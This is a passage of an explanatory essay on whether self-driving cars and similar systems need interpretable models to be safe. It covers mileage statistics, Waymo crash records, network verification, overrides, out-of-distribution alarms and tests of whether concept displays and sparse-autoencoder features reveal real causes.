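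Another approach makes a network score named concepts, such as "yellow beak", and base its answer on those scores. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), an improved version still trailed two opaque methods in accuracy by 2.4% and 3.5%. The same paper found that a model could classify well with 512 random words as its concepts, which suggests that a network can use a concept's score without using its meaning. *Clarity* (2026) found that the concept model with the clearest reasoning was often not the most accurate. On bird photographs, the most accurate model activated many concepts that did not match what people had marked. For images, some loss of accuracy remains common, and the models that avoid it are only partly readable.

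### Planning is closer to a table

A planner that receives a list of objects with positions and speeds has much the same kind of input as Rudin's models, because perception has already turned the scene into named variables. Look tested whether hand-written planners could compete when given such input. He built sixteen from textbook methods and substituted each for UniAD's learned planner, keeping its learned perception. He then ran them in a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recordings of real streets.

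Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best, a hand-written planner, scored 41.8 out of 100, against 32.0 for UniAD's. It searched for a drivable path around obstacles, then adjusted speed and steering to minimise a written list of penalties. It hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit one in 31. An engineer can see which penalty made the hand-written planner reject a path, although a computer search on recorded drives set the weights of those penalties.

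UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The hand-written planner also brought no improvement when another car steered straight at it. In a second simulator, which gave planners the true positions of all objects, the best of Look's planners scored 90.4 and an earlier hand-written one scored 92.1. The best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 90.6, and a learned planner with rules that refined its output scored 92.9. So a readable planner need not score much lower than a learned one, though the top scores went to systems with a learned part.

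Recent work on models that go directly from images to driving reports gains in interpretability, in a much weaker sense of the word, without a loss of performance. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a model to use fewer, more localised features, and it broke fewer traffic rules in simulation. Maps of these features show which regions of the image affected the driving, but Rudin objects that such maps don't show how a network uses what is in those regions. The training method also discourages redundant features, which may have improved the driving for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

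*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) extracts features that people can recognise from inside a driving model, and changing one of them alters the planned path predictably. The model's planned paths were on average 1.40 metres from the recorded ones, slightly closer than those of three competitors, which averaged 1.48 to 1.50 metres. The model was small, used one camera and was tested on recordings. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanation to become harder, and perhaps intractable, as models grow.

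Rudin proposes that nobody deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require developers to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The strict rule would have little effect on pedestrian detection, where no equally accurate readable model exists. The milder rule would suit planners, since Look's experiment is the kind of comparison it would require.

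### Kroll's reply

Kroll calls talk of inscrutable systems a "category error". People build a system for a purpose, choose its methods and data, and decide that it is good enough to use. Outsiders can examine all these decisions even if nobody can read the weights. They can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Where they cannot, Kroll blames the power of the companies and agencies that control the information. He describes it as malpractice to use a system that its controllers have not properly validated. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, similarly argues that calling AI "unexplainable" can distort judgements about whether existing liability rules are adequate.

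Scientific practice gives some support for trusting what people cannot follow. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys' point that physicists relied on simulations that were inscrutable in practice. The Tempe crash also supports Kroll. People decided to delay braking by one second and to disable the car's factory-installed automatic braking, and they left out a requirement to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators found these decisions without interpreting any of the system's parameters.

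Kroll and Rudin agree that attaching an explanation to each output is a poor remedy. Rudin would change the model, while Kroll would examine the people and procedures around it. Kroll's approach depends heavily on specifications. He argues that if a specification properly reflects a system's goals, meeting it shows the system is fit for its purpose. A pedestrian detector has no such specification, only examples and any requirements people thought to write down.

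Kroll gives the example of a lender's model that might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans, and says that validation should lead the lender to reject it. The validators would first have to discover that the model was using clothes. They could do that without reading its weights, by altering an applicant's clothes in the data and checking whether the score changed, but only if someone had thought that clothes might matter.

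## The argument that safety requires explanation

A car or a weapon may also depend on something that nobody thought to check. That worry leads to an argument with four premises:

1. A function that can injure people who did not accept the risk needs justified confidence in its safety before anyone uses it.
2. Tests alone cannot give that confidence.
3. Knowing why the system acts as it does would supply what the tests lack.
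4. Opaque models withhold that knowledge.

Someone who accepts all four premises will want to keep opaque models out of such functions. But the premises justify a ban only if explanation is the only way to cover what tests miss, and much of the disagreement is about whether other ways exist.

### Why confidence has to come first

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on car safety, distinguishes how safe a car is from how confident anyone can be that it is safe. A car may be safe even if nobody has good reason to think so. Since people outside the car cannot opt out of the risk, it seems fair to ask the developer to justify believing the car is safe before it sets off.

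One objection is that people also die while developers wait to release self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, that crashes were killing roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars that crash only slightly less than people do would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But the study assumes that the cars are slightly safer than people, so a developer who cannot tell whether its car is 10% safer than a human driver or 10% more dangerous cannot use it to justify a release. The objection therefore assumes the confidence in the car's safety that the premise requires.

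A better objection is that the confidence needed depends on how many people the cars can hurt. If ten cars each drove 50,000 miles in their first year, with software that caused deaths at ten times the usual rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.05. At Waymo's present 4 million miles a week, the same software would cause a death roughly every 16 days. A developer can therefore start small and gather evidence as it expands, and Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that adapt in the same way. The premise still holds in a revised form, which is that a developer needs more confidence in the software before it adds more cars.

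### How many miles would be enough

If the probability of a death in any one mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This probability falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. So if the death rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be less than 5%. After *n* miles without a death, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

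Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the test requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

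*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers a car that has a fatal accident once in a million hours on average. After a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour, there is a 37% chance that the car has had no fatal accident, and its record then looks the same as that of a car that never has one. Developers can run billions of miles in a simulator instead, but then they need evidence that simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones.

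It is easy to misread what a 95% bound means. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, it does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to say how likely the car was to be safe before the road test began. Zhao and colleagues ask for only a modest statement of this kind. The assessor gives a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal, a death rate of ε, and the method then assumes the worst about everything else. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as the human rate *p* is no lower than

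θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

Suppose a self-driving car is meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that it meets this goal needs 69 million miles of driving to reach 95% confidence in human-level safety, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

Engineers' knowledge before driving begins can therefore replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving. This knowledge must be well founded, because under the formula unfounded optimism reduces the required mileage just as much. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could gain it by using conventional methods to verify a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car. The calculation does not require an explanation of the learned model.

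### Waymo's record

When *Certified Control* appeared in 2021, Waymo claimed to have driven about 20 million miles. By March 2026, its cars had driven more than ten times that distance without a human driver. Waymo estimated that they had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

The percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo's dashboard reports a reduction of 94.05%, or 47 crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo's cars had 3. For three observed crashes, the standard 95% interval for the underlying average is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing those figures by 50 gives the range for March in the table, which also includes Waymo's later update.

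| | To March 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
| Serious crashes expected of human drivers | About 50 | About 58 |
| Serious crashes involving Waymo's cars | 3 | 3 |
| Reduction | 94% | 95% |
| 95% range for the reduction | 83% to 99% | 85% to 99% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between 3 and 58. The ranges are calculated as if the human figure were exact, which it isn't, but even a large error in that figure could not make the record a bad one.

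The combined figure is more certain than the figures for some individual cities. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes by June, and Waymo's cars had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected.

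Waymo says, however, that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. Waymo's record includes a death in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

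### What could be wrong with the figures

Waymo collects, analyses and publishes these numbers itself. It could not easily hide a serious crash, because American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, and anyone can download Waymo's list and match it to the government's. Classification leaves more room for error. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double to six and the reduction would fall to 90%.

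The choice of benchmark probably matters more. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones and people in old cars. Beating that average reduces injuries, but a regulator might reasonably expect a machine to match an attentive, sober driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive in each city. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that separated out newer cars. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from recent model years, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

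For injuries of any severity, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. The benchmark covers surface streets in cities with little snow and does not account for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The results are therefore good evidence about safety on those streets, but they only weakly support conclusions about driving on a motorway in a blizzard.

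Waymo also changed its software while collecting the data. Its figures pool every release, so they describe an average across different versions of the software. Evidence about a single release would arrive only after the public had been exposed to it. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so Waymo would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that a particular release has fewer. At more than 4 million miles a week, that would take less than four weeks. Doing the same for deaths at the national rate would take well over a year, and by then the release would be out of date.

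In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If only Waymo's count is treated as uncertain, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

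The institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which raises the human rate if those districts are dense and dangerous. The institute decided for itself which crashes to include, but it relied on crash reports filed by companies and on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that present data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

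The premise that tests alone cannot give confidence is partly out of date. Crash records from large fleets can now show that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Road tests still cannot show that they cause fewer deaths, or show how safe a new software release is before the public encounters it. Waymo relies on a safety case before release and uses its crash record as a check afterwards. Some of its other evidence comes from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of collisions when it replaced the other driver.

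### What an explanation would add

Explaining a model's predictions can reveal a danger that testing misses. *The Role of Machine Learning in Spine Surgery* describes a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home people who needed that care. Testing the model against the same records would not have exposed the danger, since the records supported the prediction. Doctors could spot it once they saw the pattern, because they already knew about asthma.

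Testers can also use an explanation to decide what to test. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian carrying a large mirror once every 20 million miles on average, and fails to brake half the time. The fault would appear once every 40 million miles on average, so engineers would have to drive 120 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it. If an explanation led them to suspect mirrors, they would have a 97% chance of seeing the fault in five staged tests.

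Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people place too much importance on explanations. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* responds to the view that people should trust a computer's recommendation only if it is accurate and comes with reasons. London points out that doctors often trust treatments without knowing why they work. Aspirin is one of his examples, but lithium is a better one because researchers still cannot explain why it works, though doctors have used it for decades to stabilise patients' moods. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of opaque medical AI, calls London's argument the best objection to its own position.

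London also argues that explanations can mislead. As *The Deception of Certainty* summarises the point, some treatments rested on causal theories that later turned out to be wrong. In one well-known case, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, on the sensible theory that irregular beats lead to sudden death. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Doctors could see that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but only the trial showed that the treatment was killing people. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's conclusion that where causal knowledge is fragmentary, "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task".

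His critics reply that a successful trial is weaker evidence for a learned model than for a drug. According to a rebuttal in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. *Stop comparing spells* adds that such a failure can go unnoticed until it harms someone. The difference is even greater for driving, because a car's software may have changed several times since its last 100 million miles, while a lithium tablet made this year has the same active ingredient as last year's.

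Rare cases are a problem for drugs too. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, the trial rules out only rates above one in a thousand, by the same arithmetic as for miles. Doctors accept this partly because they keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale, and partly because the patient has agreed to take it. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from a self-driving car. A fault in a car's software is also present in every car that runs the same release, so more people can be hurt before anyone has traced the first case.

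These replies show that validation has limits, but not that explanation overcomes them. Even if engineers in Phoenix knew exactly which features their pedestrian detector uses, they couldn't predict how it would do in a Boston winter without knowing how people there dress and what snow does to a camera image. Explanation helped in the asthma case because doctors had the equivalent knowledge. Explanations are also a poor way to show that nothing is wrong. Finding that a bear detector relies on snow reveals one fault, but there may be others that nobody has asked about. Some faults are also outside the model. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one that was most clearly the company's fault involved a wheel that came off.

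Knowing why a system acts as it does is therefore useful mainly for guiding further tests. This helps especially before release, when tests are weakest, but it is not enough to show that safety requires explanation.

### Proofs about an opaque network

Opaque models don't show why they produce their outputs, but engineers may be able to get some of the confidence they want without that explanation. One way is to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a given range.

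A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Each unit ends with the usual step of replacing negative totals with zero, called ReLU:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(1 − 2*x*)

output = 1 − (*h*₁ + *h*₂)

Suppose the input *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and safety requires the output never to fall below 0.75. Testing a million values of *x* would leave infinitely many untested. A proof can instead cover the whole range by calculating bounds for each step of the network. As *x* goes from 0.4 to 0.6, 2*x* − 1 goes from −0.2 to 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. By the same reasoning, *h*₂ also lies between 0 and 0.2. Their sum is at most 0.4, so the output is at least 0.6.

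That is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. The calculation allows both units to reach 0.2 at once, but whenever one is positive the other is zero. Splitting the range at 0.5, where the units switch, fixes this. From 0.4 to 0.5, *h*₁ is always zero and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, so the output is at least 0.8. From 0.5 to 0.6 the roles are reversed, and the output is again at least 0.8. The two halves cover every possible input, so the output never falls below 0.8, which is also its true minimum.

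The number of splits is the problem, because each hidden unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, published a program called Reluplex that avoids most of the splits, and they tried it on the 45 networks that replaced the aircraft collision-avoidance table. One statement they checked was that a network would never output an instruction to carry on as before when another aircraft was flying fast towards the drone from straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the statement applied, in less than eight hours in total. For another statement the program ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks, and for a third it found an input that made the statement false.

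These proofs cover single instructions, but a collision develops over many. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flew in a straight line. They still found encounters that ended in a collision. Researchers had by then spent five years proving properties of these networks, but nobody had proved that the aircraft would miss each other.

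Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger networks. In 2022 an annual competition for verification programs included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. The model that NVIDIA shrinks to fit into a car has about 2 billion. Besides size, another obstacle is specifying what to prove. For the image classifier, the programs had to prove that small changes to particular photographs would not alter its answer. For collision avoidance, engineers can describe an approaching aircraft with a few numbers, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable specification, so nobody can state the property most worth proving about it.

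### Overrides

Engineers can also leave the model unproved and limit what it is able to do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* works out a rule for the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

safe distance = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *t* is the response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the safe distance is about 23 metres. A short program can brake whenever the gap falls below that distance, regardless of what the learned planner proposes or why.

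A hand-written safety rule can respond only to objects that the system has detected. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car with a rule-based emergency brake. The rule applies the brake when an object is too close, but it relies on a neural network to detect the object. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake does not come on.

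Shared weaknesses like this can cancel most of an override's benefit. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once in a million miles and an override catches 90% of such errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million miles. If half of the planner's errors come from a detector that the override also uses, the override misses all of those, and a dangerous error gets through about once in 1.8 million miles.

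Automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars shows roughly what overrides achieve in practice. According to Waymo, it reduces crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead by about 50%. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the insurance institute found that cars whose braking systems could detect pedestrians hit 27% fewer of them, but that the systems made no difference on unlit roads at night. These systems back up human drivers, and a driverless car with lidar should do better in the dark. But the existing systems catch far fewer than 90% of errors.

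*Certified Control* proposes an arrangement that depends less on the override's own perception. The complex main system must submit evidence with each action it proposes, such as lidar readings showing that the lane ahead is clear. A small separate program checks the evidence and stops the car if it is inadequate. Checking is much easier than finding a path, so the checker can be simple enough for engineers to verify. The evidence is in effect a reason for the action. It must be true and sufficient, but it need not be what produced the action.

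### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Besides overrides, which catch dangerous actions, there are safeguards that try to catch inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong. The easier version checks whether the car is still in its operating domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. For example, the car can measure rain and look up its position on a map.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why this is not enough. A Chinese road sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the model still may not have learned that sign, because it saw too few examples or for some other reason. To catch such cases, an alarm has to detect the limits of what the model has learned, which no one has written down.

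Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance look for some of those limits in simulation. They record when their parking car stays safe under different combinations of light, fog, rain and speed, then fit a decision tree to the results. In one branch of the tree, the car is within its limits at 40 km/h, outside them at 50, and within them again at 60 if there is little rain. An engineer reading the tree can see that something is wrong, probably too few simulated runs at some speeds. The mistake would have been much harder to notice if the limits had come from a neural network. Readability therefore helps safety here, in a part of the system that is small enough to read.

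Other alarms score how unusual each input looks to the network. OpenOOD, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues updated in 2023, measures how well these alarms work on photographs. Given one picture of a kind the network was trained on and one of a kind it was not, one of the leading methods gave the unfamiliar picture the higher score about 96% of the time when the two kinds were very different, but only about 78% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The similar cases are the worrying ones on a road, where an unfamiliar kind of wheelchair can look much like a familiar one.

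False alarms also limit these methods. At 30 frames a second, an alarm that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames goes off about 1.5 times a second. Engineers can require several flagged frames in a row, as with false stop signs, or they can raise the threshold, but a higher threshold lets more unfamiliar inputs through. The car also has to respond when the alarm is real. Stopping is usually the safest choice on a quiet street, but it can cause a crash on a fast road, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

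Proofs and safeguards therefore help most with planning and control, where people can say what a dangerous output looks like. They help least when perception misses a person whose image differs little from the network's usual inputs, because no rule applies and an alarm may not sound. The case for explanation is strongest in such cases, provided that the explanations engineers can get from the network identify what caused its output.

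## Whether explanations name the real causes

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the stated cause and checking whether the action changes. Suppose a car slows to 20 km/h and its display reads "pedestrian ahead". An engineer edits the pedestrian out of the camera images, leaves everything else alone and runs the software again. If the car plans to drive at 45 km/h, the pedestrian accounted for 25 km/h of the slowing. If it still plans to drive at 20 km/h, the stated reason probably made no difference.

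The comparison needs a control, because editing an image can itself change the network's output, whatever object is removed. If erasing the pedestrian raises the planned speed by 25 km/h and erasing a litter bin of the same size raises it by 5 km/h, only about 20 km/h of the increase can be attributed to the pedestrian.

An engineer can test an explanation by removing the stated cause and checking whether the car behaves differently, but a real cause can fail this test if another cause would produce the same behavior. A car that faces both a pedestrian and a red light will still stop if either one is removed, so the engineer has to remove both to see a change. A stated cause can also pass the test when a bigger one goes unmentioned. If a shadow on the road accounts for most of the slowing, the explanation "pedestrian ahead" is true but would mislead anyone trying to fix the car.

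### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. Many methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, much as training does for each parameter. A bright patch over a pedestrian suggests that the car braked for that person.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" for these maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned, and then redrew the maps. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. Simpler maps based on plain slopes did change, so they passed the checks. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters, not that it marks the cause.

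Motzkus and Bernhard use heat maps as supporting evidence but describe several ways the maps can mislead. Part of a driving network may respond to the weather or lighting, which has no particular place in the image, or to the car's speed, which is not in the image at all. In one planner they studied, the way the network processes wide images can make the centre of the map bright regardless of the scene. Because the road and the car ahead are usually in the centre of a driving image, this fault can easily be mistaken for sensible attention.

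### Concepts built into the decision

Kenny and colleagues, at MIT and Motional, built the explanation into the planner itself. Their system, CW-Net (short for Concept-Wrapper Network), appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, nearly two years after the preprint. It inserts a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", into a trained planner:

sensor data → existing network → concept values → scores for possible trajectories

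According to MIT News, the layer learned its concepts from 130 million labelled driving scenes, and the researchers also trained the system to mimic the original planner's decisions. A display shows the concept values as the car drives. Tomov, one of the Motional researchers, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving ability was within 1% of that of leading planners.

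The researchers call the explanations causally faithful. According to Tomov, the final stage acts only on the concept values, so anything that affects the choice of trajectory has to pass through them. An engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, run the final stage again and see whether it chooses a different trajectory. The argument applies only to a planner that contains the concept layer. If a company used the original planner to drive and CW-Net only to explain that planner's decisions, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another would apply.

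The track tests used an experimental planner with known gaps. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. This disproved the driver's explanation but did not fully confirm the display's, since something else at that spot might have stopped the car. Researchers could test the display's explanation by setting the phantom vehicle's value to zero and seeing whether the planner drove on.

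If the phantom vehicle caused the planner's action, the display correctly identified the cause even though no such vehicle was on the road. That is all faithfulness requires, and knowing the cause is more useful to an engineer looking for a fault than an accurate description of the road.

In the cyclist test, by contrast, the display ruled out a reassuring but wrong explanation without showing the real cause. The safety driver had assumed that the planner was stopping for a cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. The driver saw that the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low and became more careful. Researchers later worked out that the backup braking system had stopped the car, which the display could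 not show because that system was outside the planner.

A test with parked cars is weaker evidence. Kenny and colleagues ran it with a variant of the system in which the concept values had no effect on the driving:

sensor data → existing network → scores for possible trajectories

existing network → concept values, for display only

A concept value obtained this way shows that the network holds information about parked cars, but the planner may not use it. Kenny and colleagues also left out a fourth case because the concept had not made the car brake.

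Even when the concepts determine how the car drives, the concept with the highest value on the display may not be the most important cause. Suppose the final stage multiplied each value by a weight. A concept with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 would contribute 0.09 to a trajectory's score. One with a value of 0.3 and a weight of 2 would contribute 0.6, but a passenger who saw only the values would think the first concept mattered more.

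The concept values are often wrong about the road, too. The preprint gives a precision of 23%, meaning that a concept was present in 23% of the cases where CW-Net reported it, and a recall of 77%, meaning that CW-Net reported 77% of the cases where a concept was present. At those rates, CW-Net makes 77 correct reports and about 258 false ones for every 100 real cases. Precision tends to be low when a concept is rare. If a concept applies in 1% of scenes, false reports in only 2.6% of the other scenes would produce these figures. Someone watching the display would still find that most reports were false. According to The Rundown, the published paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

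Kenny and colleagues concede that CW-Net cannot explain why a concept became active. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data, but the display did not show what in the scene had triggered it, which could have been a shadow or the shape of a wall. An engineer would need to know this to fix the fault, but the concept is activated by the part of the network before the concept layer, which remains opaque.

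A concept's value may also carry information that its name doesn't describe, as with the image classifier that worked well with random words as its concepts. For example, the system could learn to use a small difference in the value for "close to cyclist", such as 0.31 instead of 0.34, to carry information about the width of the road.

CW-Net helped people predict what a car would do. The preprint describes an online study with 120 people. According to The Rundown, the published paper has one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts made better predictions, including in surprising situations. This is good evidence that the display is informative, but not that it shows causes. A falling barometer reading helps people predict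 rain but does not cause it. The recordings for the 99-person study came from a car that a person was driving, so they could not show whether changing a concept would have changed the car's behaviour.

### Features found inside a trained network

CW-Net can display only the concepts that its designers chose. Sparse autoencoders look for features that a network has already learned, without any labels.

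When a network processes a scene, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, *x*. A single number seldom has one meaning, because a network can pack more features into a layer than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites *x* as a sum of fixed patterns, using only some of them at a time:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a pattern that stays the same for every scene, and each *z* is that pattern's strength in the current scene. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and the sum. A common version keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. People then name each pattern, often by looking at the scenes where it is strongest.

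A layer with two units shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) for a car ahead, (0, 1) for a red light and (0.7, 0.7) for a yellow road marking. If *k* is 1, the autoencoder describes the values (1.4, 1.4) as a road marking with a strength of 2. But a car ahead and a red light, each with a strength of 1.4, would produce the same values. The autoencoder gives the shortest description, which may not be the true one, so the features need testing like any other explanation.

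Motzkus and Bernhard carried out such tests in a study from July 2026. Their main subject was GTRS, a planner that gives each possible trajectory separate scores for things like avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They measured the influence of a feature by replacing its strength with its average:

influence = average size of (score − score with the feature set to its average)

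This is the same test as erasing the pedestrian, applied inside the network. Several features that responded to a car ahead influenced the collision scores more when the trajectory was likely to hit that car, as they should. But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned this from a coincidence in the data, since drivers often come up close behind another car at traffic lights.

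Relying on the car ahead could be dangerous if its driver runs a red light. It could also help when a lorry hides the traffic light, because a queue of stopped cars is decent evidence that the light is red. The influence measure shows that the planner uses the car ahead, but an engineer still has to decide whether it should.

Motzkus and Bernhard then suppressed features they associated with errors, without retraining the planner. They report better scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable part of the road and obeying traffic lights. This shows that the features affected the planner's choices, though a feature can do so even if people have named it wrongly. In a second planner, iPad, they found that removing the rear camera's images changed none of the features, so a heat map of the rear view would not have explained anything.

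Inserting an autoencoder can make the planner drive worse. Motzkus and Bernhard preferred a version with 256 features, up to 64 of them active at once, partly because it kept information about the car's speed and direction in separate features. It reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the layer's values, and the planner scored 0.497 on a combined driving measure. A version with 1,024 features reproduced only 99.2% of the variation, but the planner scored 0.552. Evidently, a small part of what an autoencoder discards can matter a great deal for driving. Even with the preferred version, a full account of one decision could require examining up to 64 features.

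The October 2026 study *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, from Purdue University, tested whether the features that respond to a hazard are also the ones that make the car brake. The researchers edited camera images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. The edits changed the planner's output. In one scene, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop.

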